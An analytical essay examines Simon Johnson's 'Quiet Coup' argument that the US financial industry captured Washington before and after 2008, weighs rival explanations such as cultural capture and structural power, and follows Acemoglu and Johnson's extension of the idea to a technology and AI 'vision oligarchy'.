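# Simon Johnson's "Quiet Coup" Argument and Its Application to Technology and AI Companies

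## The original argument: how finance gained power in Washington

The "quiet coup" argument is that the financial industry grew so rich and so admired in the decades before the 2008 crash that the US government came to serve it, and that the industry kept this hold even after its own losses had helped cause the crisis. Simon Johnson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the argument in *The Quiet Coup* (2009), an article in The Atlantic. In 2007 and 2008 he was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, and he shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. James Kwak, a former business consultant who later became a law professor, worked on the article with him. Kwak (2009) announced it under its working title, *What the IMF Would Tell the United States, If It Could*, and the two later wrote a book, *13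 Bankers* (2010).

Regulatory capture happens when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In Fresh Air's *Fighting America's 'Financial Oligarchy'* (2009), a radio interview, Johnson used "oligarchy" for a small group with "a lot of economic power and tremendous political influence". That would fit the well-connected rich of almost any country. In their book, Johnson and Kwak narrowed the term to a group that gets its political power from its economic power and then uses that political power for its own benefit, which is a causal claim that could be false.

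### What the IMF had seen elsewhere

Johnson's model comes from emerging markets, the middle-income countries whose crises occupied the IMF in the 1990s, such as Russia, Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand. In good years, a circle of business owners close to the government borrows heavily and makes bigger, riskier bets. They expect their connections to let them pass any large losses to the state, and they are usually right. Foreign lenders encourage them because a borrower with government backing looks safe. Russian companies borrowed at least $490 billion from abroad this way in about five years.

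Then credit tightens. The companies cannot repay, the local banks that lent to them collapse, and the government spends down its foreign currency reserves to pay for imports and cover private debts. Johnson writes in The Atlantic that the oligarchs tend to get help first, through cheap foreign currency or a tax break, while the government tries to save money at the expense of ordinary workers. But the reserves cannot cover everyone. Recovery begins only when some of the elite lose out, and the IMF withholds its loan until it believes the government will let that happen. In Thailand and Indonesia in 1997, the real fight was over which powerful families would lose their banks.

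Johnson is generalising as a practitioner from cases he knew, and he doesn't count how many crises fit the pattern. One reader of Kwak's announcement pointed out that the IMF's critics have long accused it of squeezing those same ordinary workers, which is not how the article portrays the fund. Still, the pattern gives Johnson something specific to look for in the United States, where lenders had just stopped lending overnight, as they had in Seoul and Moscow.

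Johnson's account of the United States has five steps. An industry grows wealthier, its wealth brings it influence, and that influence wins it favourable policy. When a crisis comes, the government has to rescue the industry's firms because of their size, and the firms remain powerful afterwards.

### Wealth into influence

From 1973 to 1985, financial firms never earned more than 16 percent of US domestic corporate profits. Their share reached 19 percent in 1986, moved between 21 and 30 percent in the 1990s, and hit 41 percent in the 2000s. Pay in finance also rose, according to the government's national accounts. From 1948 to 1982, it averaged between 99 and 108 percent of the average across all private industry. By 2007, it had reached 181 percent.

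These numbers are solid evidence that finance grew rich, but not of why. Several of the causes Johnson lists had little to do with lobbying. Volatile interest rates in the 1980s made bond trading lucrative, bankers invented securitization (bundling loans into securities they could sell), and an ageing population had more retirement savings to invest. Arnold Kling, an economist who largely agreed with the book in his Econlib review (2010), adds cheap computers, which made complicated financial instruments practical.

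Testifying to the House Committee on Financial Services in July, Johnson (2009) said that finance became big relative to the economy "largely because of these political decisions", meaning deregulation from the Reagan years onwards. If so, policy enriched the industry before the industry used its wealth to influence policy. The account he gave on Fresh Air best explains this order. In that account, some of the first deregulation was probably sensible, and the firms that made money from it "plowed it back into political access". The five steps therefore form a loop that could have started without capture.

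The financial industry gained influence through three channels. The most obvious was campaign money, as banking and securities firms had become some of the largest contributors to political campaigns. Another was the revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and the government bodies that oversee it. Robert Rubin went from co-chairman of Goldman Sachs to Treasury secretary and then to a senior post at Citigroup. Henry Paulson went from chief executive of Goldman to Treasury secretary. Alan Greenspan became a consultant to Pimco, a major bond investor, after chairing the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

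The third channel was belief, which Johnson thinks mattered most. In the crudest political systems, he writes, the powerful get their way through violence, and in a typical emerging market they use bribes. In Washington, he argues, envelopes of cash were "probably a sideshow", because the industry had built up cultural capital, meaning a belief that people adopt partly for the prestige it confers. Here the belief was that big banks and free financial markets were good for America. Unlike tobacco companies, banks at the height of their influence seldom had to buy favours. Officials already agreed with them, so many of the banks' battles, Johnson and Kwak write, "were won in advance".

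Officials came to agree with the financial industry partly because its profits suggested that the people making them must know what they were doing. Finance had also become so mathematical that outsiders felt unqualified to object. Finance professors took jobs and consultancies in the industry; Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, both Nobel laureates, joined the board of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which later collapsed. Johnson recalls an early-2008 meeting of senior policy makers from several rich countries at which the chair said, to general approval, that the best training for a central-bank governor was working as an investment banker. When Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, asked at a 2005 symposium whether financial innovation had increased risk, Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied that spreading risk had made the system safer.

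Belief also explains, as bribery cannot, why deference to banks persisted when presidents and parties changed. In his House testimony, Johnson noted that the Obama administration was ready to act boldly elsewhere, as with its $800 billion stimulus, but treated the banks gently. He described officials as "utterly convinced by whatever the banks told them" and called the process "cultural capture", an idea Kwak later developed into a theory.

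This is also the hardest part of the argument to check. An official who came to believe in free markets in graduate school or during the long boom of the 1990s would have behaved just like one whom bankers had won over. Johnson illustrates the revolving door with a handful of famous careers and does not compare them with those of officials who never worked in finance. His examples show that officials and bankers had contact and shared an outlook, but not whether the contact produced the outlook.

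### Influence into policy: the defeat of Brooksley Born

From this mixture of money, connections and belief Johnson derives what he calls a river of deregulatory policies. His list, with the technical items glossed:

- free movement of capital across borders;
- repeal of the Depression-era separation between commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, and investment banks, which deal in securities;
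- a congressional ban on regulating credit-default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults;
- large increases in leverage, the amount that investment banks could borrow against each dollar of their own;
- light enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission;
- an international agreement that let banks measure their own riskiness;
- a deliberate failure to update the rules as finance changed.

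Some of these were acts of Congress, and others were things regulators left undone, and the causes of those are much harder to identify. Johnson and Kwak trace the ban on regulating derivatives in the most detail.

In 1998 Brooksley Born headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which had jurisdiction over certain derivatives traded on exchanges. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency or a bond. Nobody was sure who, if anyone, could oversee the custom contracts that banks arranged privately with clients. In a decade, that market had grown from almost nothing to more than $70 trillion in face value (the sums the contracts refer to) and more than $2.5 trillion in market value. Orange County in California and Procter & Gamble had both lost large sums on derivatives in 1994, and lawsuits had exposed salesmen lying to clients. Congress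 investigated, but the industry fought off legislation with the help of friends in government.

Born proposed to issue a "concept paper", a document that would only ask whether regulation should be stronger. Greenspan, Rubin and Rubin's deputy, Larry Summers, all opposed even that. Michael Greenberger, who worked for Born, recalled Summers telling Born by telephone that he had thirteen bankers in his office who said she would cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. She issued the paper in May, and no crisis followed. In October Congress passed a moratorium that stopped her agency from regulating custom derivatives. The next year a presidential working group that included Summers and Greenspan recommended exempting them from federal regulation, and in December 2000 President Clinton signed the exemption into law. By 2008 the face value of these derivatives had passed $680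 trillion.

Johnson's original article described Born's 1998 effort as an attempt to regulate credit-default swaps. The book's account is more accurate, because Born wanted to regulate custom derivatives in general, and credit-default swaps were still too rare in 1998 for anyone to measure.

The episode is strong evidence that very senior officials took the industry's side against a regulator who had only asked a question, but weaker evidence of why they did. The account of the phone call rests on Greenberger's memory, and Johnson and Kwak admit that they do not know who the thirteen bankers were or whether they were in the room. They think it more likely that Summers reached his own conclusion, which happened to match the bankers'. This is central to their argument, since a shared worldview makes conspiracy unnecessary. A sceptic could reply that if Summers would have opposed Born anyway,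 the bankers' influence does not explain much.

It is also unclear how much harm the defeat of derivatives regulation did. Kling conjectures in Econlib that the country would still have had a housing bubble and a crisis if derivatives had been regulated. Johnson gave this some support on Fresh Air, saying that the toxic assets came mostly from simpler things, bad housing loans and the securities that bankers built on them. Derivatives look more important in explaining who needed rescuing. The insurer AIG had sold protection on more than $400 billion of securities, much of it tied to such loans, and by early 2009 the government had committed about $180 billion to prevent the company's collapse.

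### The rescue and its terms

A firm is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that everyone expects the government to save it. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15, 2008, funding for the whole US financial sector dried up overnight, even though Lehman was much smaller than Citigroup or Bank of America. Johnson said in his testimony that officials then faced a choice of "bailout or collapse".

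Johnson does not dispute that officials were right to rescue the big banks. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Simon Johnson, Big Banks, Hard Caps, and the Populist Moment* (2011), he said that letting them fail in autumn 2008 would have caused a global economic catastrophe. He objects to the terms of the rescues. Officials arranged them over weekends, one deal at a time and without published principles. In October 2008, they invested in nine large banks on the same day. Warren Buffett had invested in Goldman Sachs a few weeks earlier, and according to Johnson he got a higher interest rate than the Treasury did and a much better deal on options to buy shares. In a later rescue of Citigroup, the government converted its preferred stock into common stock at well above the market price. Bank of America won its second rescue in January 2009 after warning that it might abandon its purchase of Merrill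 Lynch, another failing firm.

The comparison with Buffett is the most telling of these because it shows the terms a private investor got from the same firm at nearly the same time. It is not conclusive, since a government trying to stop a panic has reasons to be generous, and Johnson allows that some of the deals may have been reasonable at the time. But the need to stop a panic explains the lack of conditions less well. In Connecticut Public's *A Fix For Banks Too Big To Fail* (2010), Johnson complained that the leading bankers kept their bonuses, their staff and even the boards of directors that had supervised the collapse.

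Johnson's description of a coup depends on the banks having kept their power after the crash. He argued in 2009 that the big banks had gained political strength since the crisis began, because a fragile system made the threat of another failure more frightening. He therefore saw two problems, the banks' finances and their political power, where the Treasury saw only one. To repair the finances, he recommended what the IMF would tell any other country to do, which was to take over the insolvent banks temporarily, wipe out the shareholders, replace the managers, clean up the books and sell the banks again, at a long-run cost of perhaps $1.5 trillion. But he thought that new managers at banks of the same size would just become the new oligarchs. His slogan was "Anything that is too big to fail is too big to exist," and he wanted the government to sell the banks in pieces and limit the size of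 the rest.

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Johnson (2010) argued against relying on better regulation of big banks. Better supervision requires a regulator who can spot the excess risk, stand up to the bank's experts, resist pressure from Congress and the White House, and impose measures too complicated to defend in public. If the earlier steps of the argument are right, the country will not have such a regulator. Enforcing a limit on size would take less expertise and political independence.

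### Where the analogy stops

Johnson acknowledged a limit to his comparison between the United States and emerging markets. Emerging-market governments reform because they run out of foreign currency, and the IMF can then refuse to lend until they defeat some of their oligarchs. The United States pays its foreign debts in dollars, which it can print, so it never has to go to the IMF and no outside lender can force it to reform. Johnson feared that it might therefore spend years rescuing banks one by one without really recovering, as Japan had in the 1990s. In his more hopeful scenario, a worldwide collapse would frighten American leaders into acting.

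This concession matters more than the article acknowledges. In the emerging-market story, the shortage of money both exposes the elite's losses and breaks its hold on power. Without that shortage, the analogy may still describe the American problem correctly, but the usual remedy is missing, and a captured government would have to reform itself.

### What *13 Bankers* added

The book finds a partial remedy in American history. Thomas Jefferson warned that the Bank of the United States was a political threat. Kling noticed that Johnson and Kwak, though they lean left, also sympathise with Andrew Jackson's suspicion of concentrated finance. Theodore Roosevelt used antitrust law against the industrial trusts, many of which the banker J. P. Morgan had financed, and the banking laws of the 1930s kept finance safe for over fifty years. No foreign lender forced the United States to take these steps.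 Johnson and Kwak are less admiring of the Federal Reserve's founding. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they write that the bankers behind the plan wanted a public "bailout mechanism" for speculative crashes with as little government control as possible.

The title of Johnson and Kwak's book *13 Bankers* refers to both Summers's call to Born and a White House meeting on March 27, 2009, the day after Kwak announced the article, between President Obama and the chief executives of thirteen of the largest financial institutions. Afterward, everyone said that they were all in this together. Johnson and Kwak ask why the government needed these particular bankers, when it was the government that was keeping their firms alive. They argue that the administration could not picture a prosperous economy without big, highly profitable banks, and so gave up its advantage when the banks were weakest. When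 Obama went to New York that September to ask Wall Street to support reform, no chief executive of a major bank attended.

The book also adds a measure of the banks' size. In 1983 the largest American bank, Citibank, had assets equal to 3.2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the economy produces in a year. When Obama met the thirteen bankers, the figure was 16.4 percent for Bank of America and 14.7 percent for JPMorgan Chase. Johnson and Kwak single out six banks: those two, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Johnson (2011) updated the totals using revised official data.

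| Date | Assets of the six banks, as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 17.1 percent |
| End of 2006 | just under 55 percent |
| End of September 2010 | 64 percent |

The ratio is a rough gauge of how much harm a failure could do and how large a rescue might have to be. It does not mean that six firms owned most of the economy, because it compares a stock of assets with a yearly flow of output. It is also relevant to the fifth step, since the six firms were bigger after the crisis than before it.

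Johnson and Kwak proposed a hard cap on bank size. In a paper for an IMF seminar, Johnson wrote that no bank should have liabilities above 4 percent of GDP, then about $500 billion, and that most investment banks should stay below about 2 percent because they take more risk. In interviews he sometimes applied the 4 percent to assets, which makes little difference for a bank funded mostly by borrowing. Bank of America would have had to shrink to about a quarter of its size. Johnson conceded that nobody could derive the right number, but said it had to be small enough that a politician would let a bank of that size fail. He also told the Senate that there was no evidence of economies of scale in banking above $100 billion in assets, so even banks at the cap would be larger than their customers needed.

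Readers of Kling's review doubted that smaller banks would have less political power. One pointed out that farmers win subsidies without being large, and that small banks can lobby together. Another cited Canada, where a few banks dominate the system, and suggested that regulation mattered more than size. Kling replied that small banks would at least not lobby for "too big to fail", and that politicians are less in awe of a trade association than of the head of Goldman Sachs. Johnson and Kwak expected the financial lobby to stay strong "by virtue of its sheer size", and claimed only that the cap would end the special advantages of a few giant banks. According to Bill Moyers Journal, Senator Sherrod Brown proposed a related limit in 2010, which would have held a bank's liabilities other than deposits to 3 percent of GDP. It won 33 votes in the Senate.

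## Was it capture? Shared beliefs, dependence and the record after 2009

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) conceded that the central charge of Johnson's article was hard to prove, because the officials who deregulated finance could usually give a respectable public reason for doing so.

His main example is a lawsuit that Barbara Smiley, a Californian, brought against Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees that she said broke state law. While the case was in the courts, Citibank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, that meant the fees had to follow only the rules of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its credit card business because those rules suited it. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

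This looks like capture, but a reasonable official could have argued that sparing banks fifty different sets of fee rules would make credit cheaper. Supporters made similar arguments for most of the deregulation. The crash doesn't settle the question either, because a reasonable policy can still turn out badly. Kwak doubts that the crisis was a fluke, but he can't rule it out.

He finds some conduct harder to defend. The Federal Reserve declined to examine mortgage lenders that were not banks, which seems to contradict the intent of a 1994 law. The Office of Thrift Supervision let the lender IndyMac backdate new capital to look stronger than it was. Both agencies failed to apply existing rules, and a belief in free markets does little to excuse that.

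### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak therefore asks the narrower question of why the agencies generally sided with the banks when it was debatable what served the public interest. His answer is cultural capture, meaning influence on regulators through shared identity, status and social ties rather than bribes or better arguments.

People trust those they see as members of their own group, even when the group is arbitrary. In one study that Kwak cites, participants in a Swiss army officer training programme trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, and were more trustworthy towards their own. The army had assigned the platoons at random, so the effect came from membership itself. Bank regulators and bankers had much more in common than these platoon members. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of the financial agencies registered as lobbyists,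 so a regulator could easily imagine herself working for the industry.

Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer agency visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, explaining that they worked for the bank's regulator. Regulators station employees inside large banks, which may be why this employee identified with the institution. It is hard to imagine a pollution inspector saying the same thing at a chemical plant, though this is only one anecdote.

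Status works in a similar way. Experimenters gave people a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars", supposedly for their scores but in fact more or less at random. The participants then played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players offered the stars more. Bankers had status from their wealth, their famous charitable gifts and the support of Nobel-winning economists. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and an untested theory with distinguished backers.

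People find it harder to act against those they meet regularly. After a meeting with Treasury officials in 2009, the blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little", although the guests received only cookies. Banks had far more chances than bloggers to build ties with officials. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who then ran the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Brooksley Born's old agency, estimated that more than 90 percent of its 475 meetings over the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

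The experiments make it plausible that regulators feel these pressures, but they can't show that the pressures changed a capital rule. Kwak admits that researchers will rarely be able to show that cultural capture decided an outcome. A belief can have many sources, and nobody can rerun financial policy with regulators who had different social contacts. He also grants that academic theory, conservative think tanks and ordinary elections contributed a lot to deregulation, since presidents from Reagan onwards could appoint people who already favoured it.

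Kwak himself raises a further difficulty. People have always favoured their own group and deferred to the rich, so these tendencies cannot explain a change. He replies that their effect probably grew, because finance became harder to understand and bankers' pay rose far above regulators'.

Although the idea is hard to test, Kwak argues for taking it seriously because rules that guard only against bribery and similar influence leave every other kind open, and a sophisticated lobby will use it. A government might decide to accept that risk, but he wants it to decide deliberately. This is a good argument for precautions, but it doesn't establish what happened in the 1990s.

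Some evidence from inside a regulator is more direct. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to study how it supervised banks. According to ProMarket, an economics publication, Beim reported that a number of people there thought supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks" and so were less aggressive in looking for problems. Carmen Segarra, an examiner there, later secretly recorded a supervisor pressing her to soften a finding that Goldman Sachs had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The deference looks real, but it could have come from admiration, career worries or a wish to avoid quarrels.

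### The rival explanation: structural power

If the economy depends on a bank, the bank may be able to influence policy even when officials don't admire it. Political scientists use the term "structural power" for the influence a firm has because of its place in the economy, whether or not it lobbies. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke compare this power with lobbying, campaign money and personal contacts, and use the 2008 rescues to see which mattered more.

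They start from the fact that the American and British governments both wanted every large bank to take state capital, including the healthy ones, so that taking the money would not mark a bank as weak. On October 13, 2008, Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, called in the heads of nine banks. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were healthy and did not want the money. When the head of Wells Fargo objected, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and said they would tell him the next day that his bank was short of capital. All nine banks accepted.

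In London, HSBC refused. A government adviser told Culpepper and Reinke that the bank had threatened to go to court and that ministers had no way to force it. Barclays then raised money in Qatar and Abu Dhabi, which left only the two weakest groups in the scheme.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that took state capital | Nine, healthy and weak | Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds/HBOS |
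| Amount | $125 billion | $111 billion |
| Initial dividend to the state | 5 percent | 12 percent |
| Right to buy shares later at the September 2008 price | Yes, for ten years | No |
| Chief executives | Kept their jobs | Lost their jobs |
| Result for taxpayers, as estimated in 2013 | Gain of $8–10 billion | Loss of £12 billion |

The terms that make the British deal look tougher applied mostly to banks that the state now largely owned, so the government was partly charging itself. The US government's right to buy bank shares gave taxpayers a share of the banks' recovery and brought in more than $4 billion. Of that, $3 billion came from Wells Fargo, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, none of which had needed the capital.

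Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to where the banks earned their money. HSBC made only about a fifth of its profits in Britain, so British regulators had little to threaten it with. JPMorgan did about three-quarters of its business in the United States and Wells Fargo nearly all of it. The healthy American banks gave in even though American bankers reached the top of the Treasury far more often than British ones did, and Paulson had himself run Goldman Sachs. If access to officials explained the outcome, the opposite should have happened.

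France and Germany fit the same pattern. French bankers and senior officials come from a single small elite. Still, Crédit Mutuel, the healthy bank that objected, earned 94 percent of its income in France and had to join. The French state made a small profit. Deutsche Bank, which earned 27 percent of its income in Germany, stayed out, and Germany lost about $55 billion.

This counts against Johnson's view that the generous American terms were a sign of the banks' hold on Washington. His comparison with Warren Buffett still stands, since the Treasury could have struck a worse bargain than Buffett and a better one than London. Four countries are also a small sample, and the profit figures depend on more than bargaining. The $3 billion from the three healthy banks is a small part of the gap of more than $20 billion between the American and British results, so the condition of the weakest banks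 probably mattered a great deal too.

Culpepper and Reinke also do not claim to explain the deregulation before the crisis, though they accept that banks in both countries lobbied for it and that it helped make those banks too big to fail. Their evidence is about the rescue, the fourth step of Johnson's argument, and on that step it supports his remedy better than his diagnosis. If banks draw power from their position in the economy, limiting their size addresses the cause more directly than limiting their campaign donations.

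### Telling the explanations apart

Officials may also simply have been wrong. The economist Ross Levine notes in *The Quiet Accumulation* (Freedom Frequency, 2026) that people who said in 2005 that postwar data showed no sustained national fall in American house prices were correct. Each reassurance was defensible, and the mistake was failing to connect them.

Kwak is suspicious because so many of the regulators' mistakes favoured the industry. If these were all honest errors, some should have gone against the banks, and strong objections should sometimes have changed regulators' minds. In 2003 Citibank's regulator proposed to override more state laws and received over 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it. Still, officials who had learned at university to trust markets would also err in the industry's favour,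 without any influence from bankers.

Showing that contact with bankers changed officials' minds would require comparing people with similar training but different exposure to bankers, and Johnson and Kwak offer no such comparison. An agency could make one by randomly assigning some examiners to work inside a bank and others only to visit, then checking whether those inside become more lenient.

Dependence should produce different evidence. Officials would give way even when they privately disbelieved the banks. They would give way most to the firms whose loss would do the most harm or which they had the least power to punish, whether or not they knew the executives. Minutes, memos and phone logs can show this, and Culpepper and Reinke found some evidence of it in the rescues.

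More than one of these explanations will often apply to the same case. An official who heard the bankers' warning that Larry Summers reportedly passed on to Born could have yielded because he feared the damage, trusted the bankers, or had reached the same view himself. The evidence best supports dependence as the explanation for the rescues and sincere belief as the explanation for the earlier deregulation, though how much of that belief came from the banks remains an open question.

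### The 2009 forecast

The original article's introduction in The Atlantic warned that "recovery will fail unless we break the financial oligarchy". An editor may have written the introduction, since it refers to Johnson in the third person, but he expressed a similar fear in the article itself. As stated, the forecast was wrong. The recession ended the year the article appeared, and the economy went on to grow even though nobody broke up the big banks.

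In a 2014 New York Times column, which Naked Capitalism's *Simon Johnson Reminds Us* quotes at length, Johnson observed that rich countries can borrow heavily and have trusted central banks, so they can keep large financial firms from collapsing. This explains the recovery but contradicts his original claim that recovery required a break-up.

The introduction had also accused the oligarchy of blocking essential reform. In July 2010 President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress had passed over the banks' opposition. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the first federal agency whose main job was to protect financial consumers. It also let regulators break up a bank that posed a "grave risk" to financial stability. According to Big Think's *Too Big to Fail No More*, Johnson likened the act to the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 and thought that using the breakup power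 even once would send a strong message.

A fully captured government would hardly have passed such a law. But Congress left many details to the agencies, and banks had most of the meetings with them. Kwak told ProMarket that lobbyists had widened one exemption from the mortgage rules until it covered about 95 percent of mortgages. He still thought that policy had moved modestly against the industry and that cultural capture had weakened since the crash, with banks returning to the older method of buying political support. Dougherty (2026) is harsher, arguing in *Fighting Wall Street's Monopolies* that Dodd-Frank never restructured finance as the New Deal had.

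Johnson replied to the act's defenders that the largest banks had kept their size and influence. *Geithner's Too-Big-to-Fail Legacy*, in National Review, quotes his complaint that the Obama administration had let them become "larger and arguably more powerful". In the 2014 column he added that no other industry in the United States or Britain was willing to stand up to them.

He was right that the biggest American banks stayed big. According to *Too-Big-To-Fail* (2019), an academic study of the world's largest banks, the assets of the eight American ones equalled 59 percent of GDP in 2007 and 57 percent in 2017. By mid-2026, the American banks that international regulators class as systemically important held $18.4 trillion in assets, according to the *Quarterly Report* (2026) of SIFMA, the industry's trade association. That is more than half of GDP, which was about $30 trillion in late 2025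 according to RSM's *American economy is a resilient beast even as job creation slows*.

The largest banks' size is weaker evidence of influence, because lobbying is only one possible cause. *Too-Big-To-Fail* lists it as a reason they have not shrunk, along with mergers, central-bank support and the dollar's global role. The banks are also better protected against losses. According to SIFMA, the 22 banks in the Federal Reserve's stress tests have a core capital ratio of 12 percent, 3.4 percentage points higher than in 2009.

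Johnson eventually changed his verdict, writing in *Is Too Big to Fail Over* that "the political power of the big banks has been broken" and that this form of state capture was over, although he still wanted the banks to hold more capital. If he was right, the banks lost their political hold while remaining large, which he had thought unlikely in 2009.

Recent policy makes that verdict less certain. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Barr*, reported that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in June 2026 that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could produce a credit "sugar high". Levine argued in August that a year of decisions, each defensible on its own, had widened the public safety net for finance while weakening its safeguards. Looser rules fit what Johnson expected in 2009 better than what he concluded later, though they do not prove capture.

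## From bankers to technologists: how Johnson and others extended the argument

Johnson's work on technology starts with wages rather than political influence in Washington. He wrote it with Daron Acemoglu, another MIT economist, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize with him. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) ask why some inventions made most people better off while others enriched only a few. They argue that the outcome depends on who chooses the direction of technology and whether anyone can make those people share the gains.

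### Who chooses what gets built

Acemoglu and Johnson criticize what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the assumption that whatever makes businesses more productive will eventually raise wages. For this to happen, more productive businesses have to want more workers, and competition for those workers has to push up pay. They argue that either step can fail.

The first can fail because a business hires based on what one more worker would add, not on average output per worker. They illustrate this with an old joke about a factory that employs only a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the equipment. Output per worker is enormous, but the factory has no reason to hire anyone else. More realistically, a carmaker that launches a better model needs more welders and painters, while one that buys robots to weld and paint needs fewer. Machines can also create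 new tasks. Henry Ford's factories automated a lot of work but also needed designers, technicians and clerks, and employment in American car manufacturing grew from a few thousand in 1899 to more than 400,000 in the 1920s.

The second step can fail when employers can force people to work, don't have to compete for workers, or have enough bargaining power to keep the extra profit. In medieval England, mills and other improvements roughly doubled yields per hectare between 1000 and 1300. The available evidence suggests that peasants ended up working harder and eating less, because their lords took the surplus.

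When businesses can raise output in several ways, someone has to choose among them. Acemoglu and Johnson use "vision" for the way people imagine turning knowledge into techniques, including which problems they try to solve and which drawbacks they notice. For example, nearly all the early builders of steam engines worked on engines driven by atmospheric pressure. They ignored a high-pressure design that Jacob Leupold described in 1720, though engines of that type became standard in the nineteenth century.

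Whose vision wins depends on power, and Acemoglu and Johnson think the most important kind in modern societies is the power to persuade. Their main example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the Frenchman behind the Suez Canal. In the 1880s he persuaded thousands of small investors to pay for a canal through Panama, insisted on building it at sea level without locks, and dismissed reports of disease as his enemies' lies. About 22,000 people died and the company collapsed. Lesseps commanded no army, held no political office and wasn't particularly rich, but people believed him because he had built the Suez Canal.

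The example also shows a limit to persuasion. French legislators and investors eventually stopped supporting Lesseps because anyone could see that the canal wasn't getting built. A technology's effect on wages appears much more slowly and is easier to dispute, so a mistaken vision of a technology could keep its support for longer.

### What the book takes from 2008

*Power and Progress* borrows directly from Johnson's work on finance. Acemoglu and Johnson trace persuasion to two sources, the appeal of ideas and the power to set the agenda, and use the 2008 bank rescues to explain both.

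Even critics of the familiar idea that big finance is good for everyone could end up spreading it. Michael Lewis hoped that *Liar's Poker*, his 1989 book about bond traders, would discourage people from joining firms like the one he had left, but some students wrote to ask him for career tips.

Setting the agenda means deciding which options other people consider. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that in 2008 just over a dozen bankers framed the choice as one between a rescue on generous terms and economic ruin. This framing left out supporting the banks without letting their shareholders or executives profit, prosecuting bankers who had deceived customers, doing more for struggling homeowners, and even withholding bonuses for a while. AIG paid nearly half a billion dollars in bonuses after its rescue. Nine of the largest recipients of bailout money together paid 5,000 bonuses of more than $1 million.

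Acemoglu and Johnson explain why people defer to the successful by citing an experiment in which an adult unnecessarily opened a lid before taking a toy out of a puzzle box. Children copied the useless step even though they knew it was silly, while chimpanzees skipped it. Like the experiments Kwak used, this experiment makes deference plausible but does not show that it influenced anyone at the Treasury.

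This is recognisably Johnson's 2009 argument about belief, but other parts of that argument are less prominent. Acemoglu and Johnson give the revolving door two sentences in their account of the rescue. They also put less weight on self-interest, because they think an idea spreads best when its advocates sincerely believe it, as they think the bankers did. In 2009 Lloyd Blankfein, the head of Goldman Sachs, said his firm was doing "God's work".

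The rescue is an awkward example of persuasion, though. After Lehman Brothers failed, it took no charisma to argue that more failures would be dangerous, and the comparison of American and European rescues suggested that dependence mattered at least as much as persuasion. Persuasion better explains why officials neglected some options, such as limiting the bonuses at AIG, because it is hard to see how the financial system depended on those bonuses.

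### The vision oligarchy

Acemoglu and Johnson then describe a "vision oligarchy", a small group of technology leaders with similar backgrounds, outlooks and blind spots who decide what technology is for. Their power comes from access to decision makers and influence over public opinion. They have made fortunes, they promise abundance, and journalists, politicians and academics listen to them. The more people listen, the more status and money the leaders gain, and the more easily they can promote their next idea. Acemoglu and Johnson see the same loop among the bankers.

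"Oligarchy" has a different meaning here than in *13 Bankers*, where the oligarchy worked through the government. A vision oligarchy doesn't need the government's help. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg and a few other executives and engineers at Facebook decided that its algorithm should favour posts from friends and family over those from news organisations, without consulting the company's almost 2.5 billion users. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the change for spreading misinformation and deepening political divisions. That causal claim is open to dispute, but the executives clearly made a decision with public consequences without having to capture a regulator first.

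Johnson thought technology had done harm before AI arrived. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Our Thousand Year Struggle over Technology and Prosperity*, he called the previous forty years of digital change "quite disappointing" and linked them to political polarisation through their effects on jobs and public debate. In a 2023 newspaper essay, *Big Tech is bad. Big AI will be worse*, Acemoglu and Johnson warned that Microsoft and Google had taken a large lead in shaping AI. They argued that when a few people control the distribution of information, political and economic oppression follows.

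### "Not oligarchy in the traditional sense"

Johnson (2025), in *The world according to the oligarchs*, places technology companies in a longer history of oligarchy. Classical oligarchs depended on monopoly, which let them charge far more than their goods cost to make. Antitrust law developed to stop them, but Johnson argues that enforcement has weakened over about forty years, as officials came to judge mergers and business conduct by whether they harm consumers. He adds two newer forms of oligarchic power, one of which belongs to financial firms that are too big to fail.

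The other concerns technology. Project Syndicate distributed the essay with a summary above it. According to this summary, technology has reorganised work in ways that favoured the wealthy and highly educated and made life harder for everyone else, and this will accelerate because the dominant technology companies are "increasingly in control of government". That phrase is much closer to describing a coup than anything in the definition of the vision oligarchy. But editors often write such summaries, so it is weak evidence that Johnson himself would go that far.

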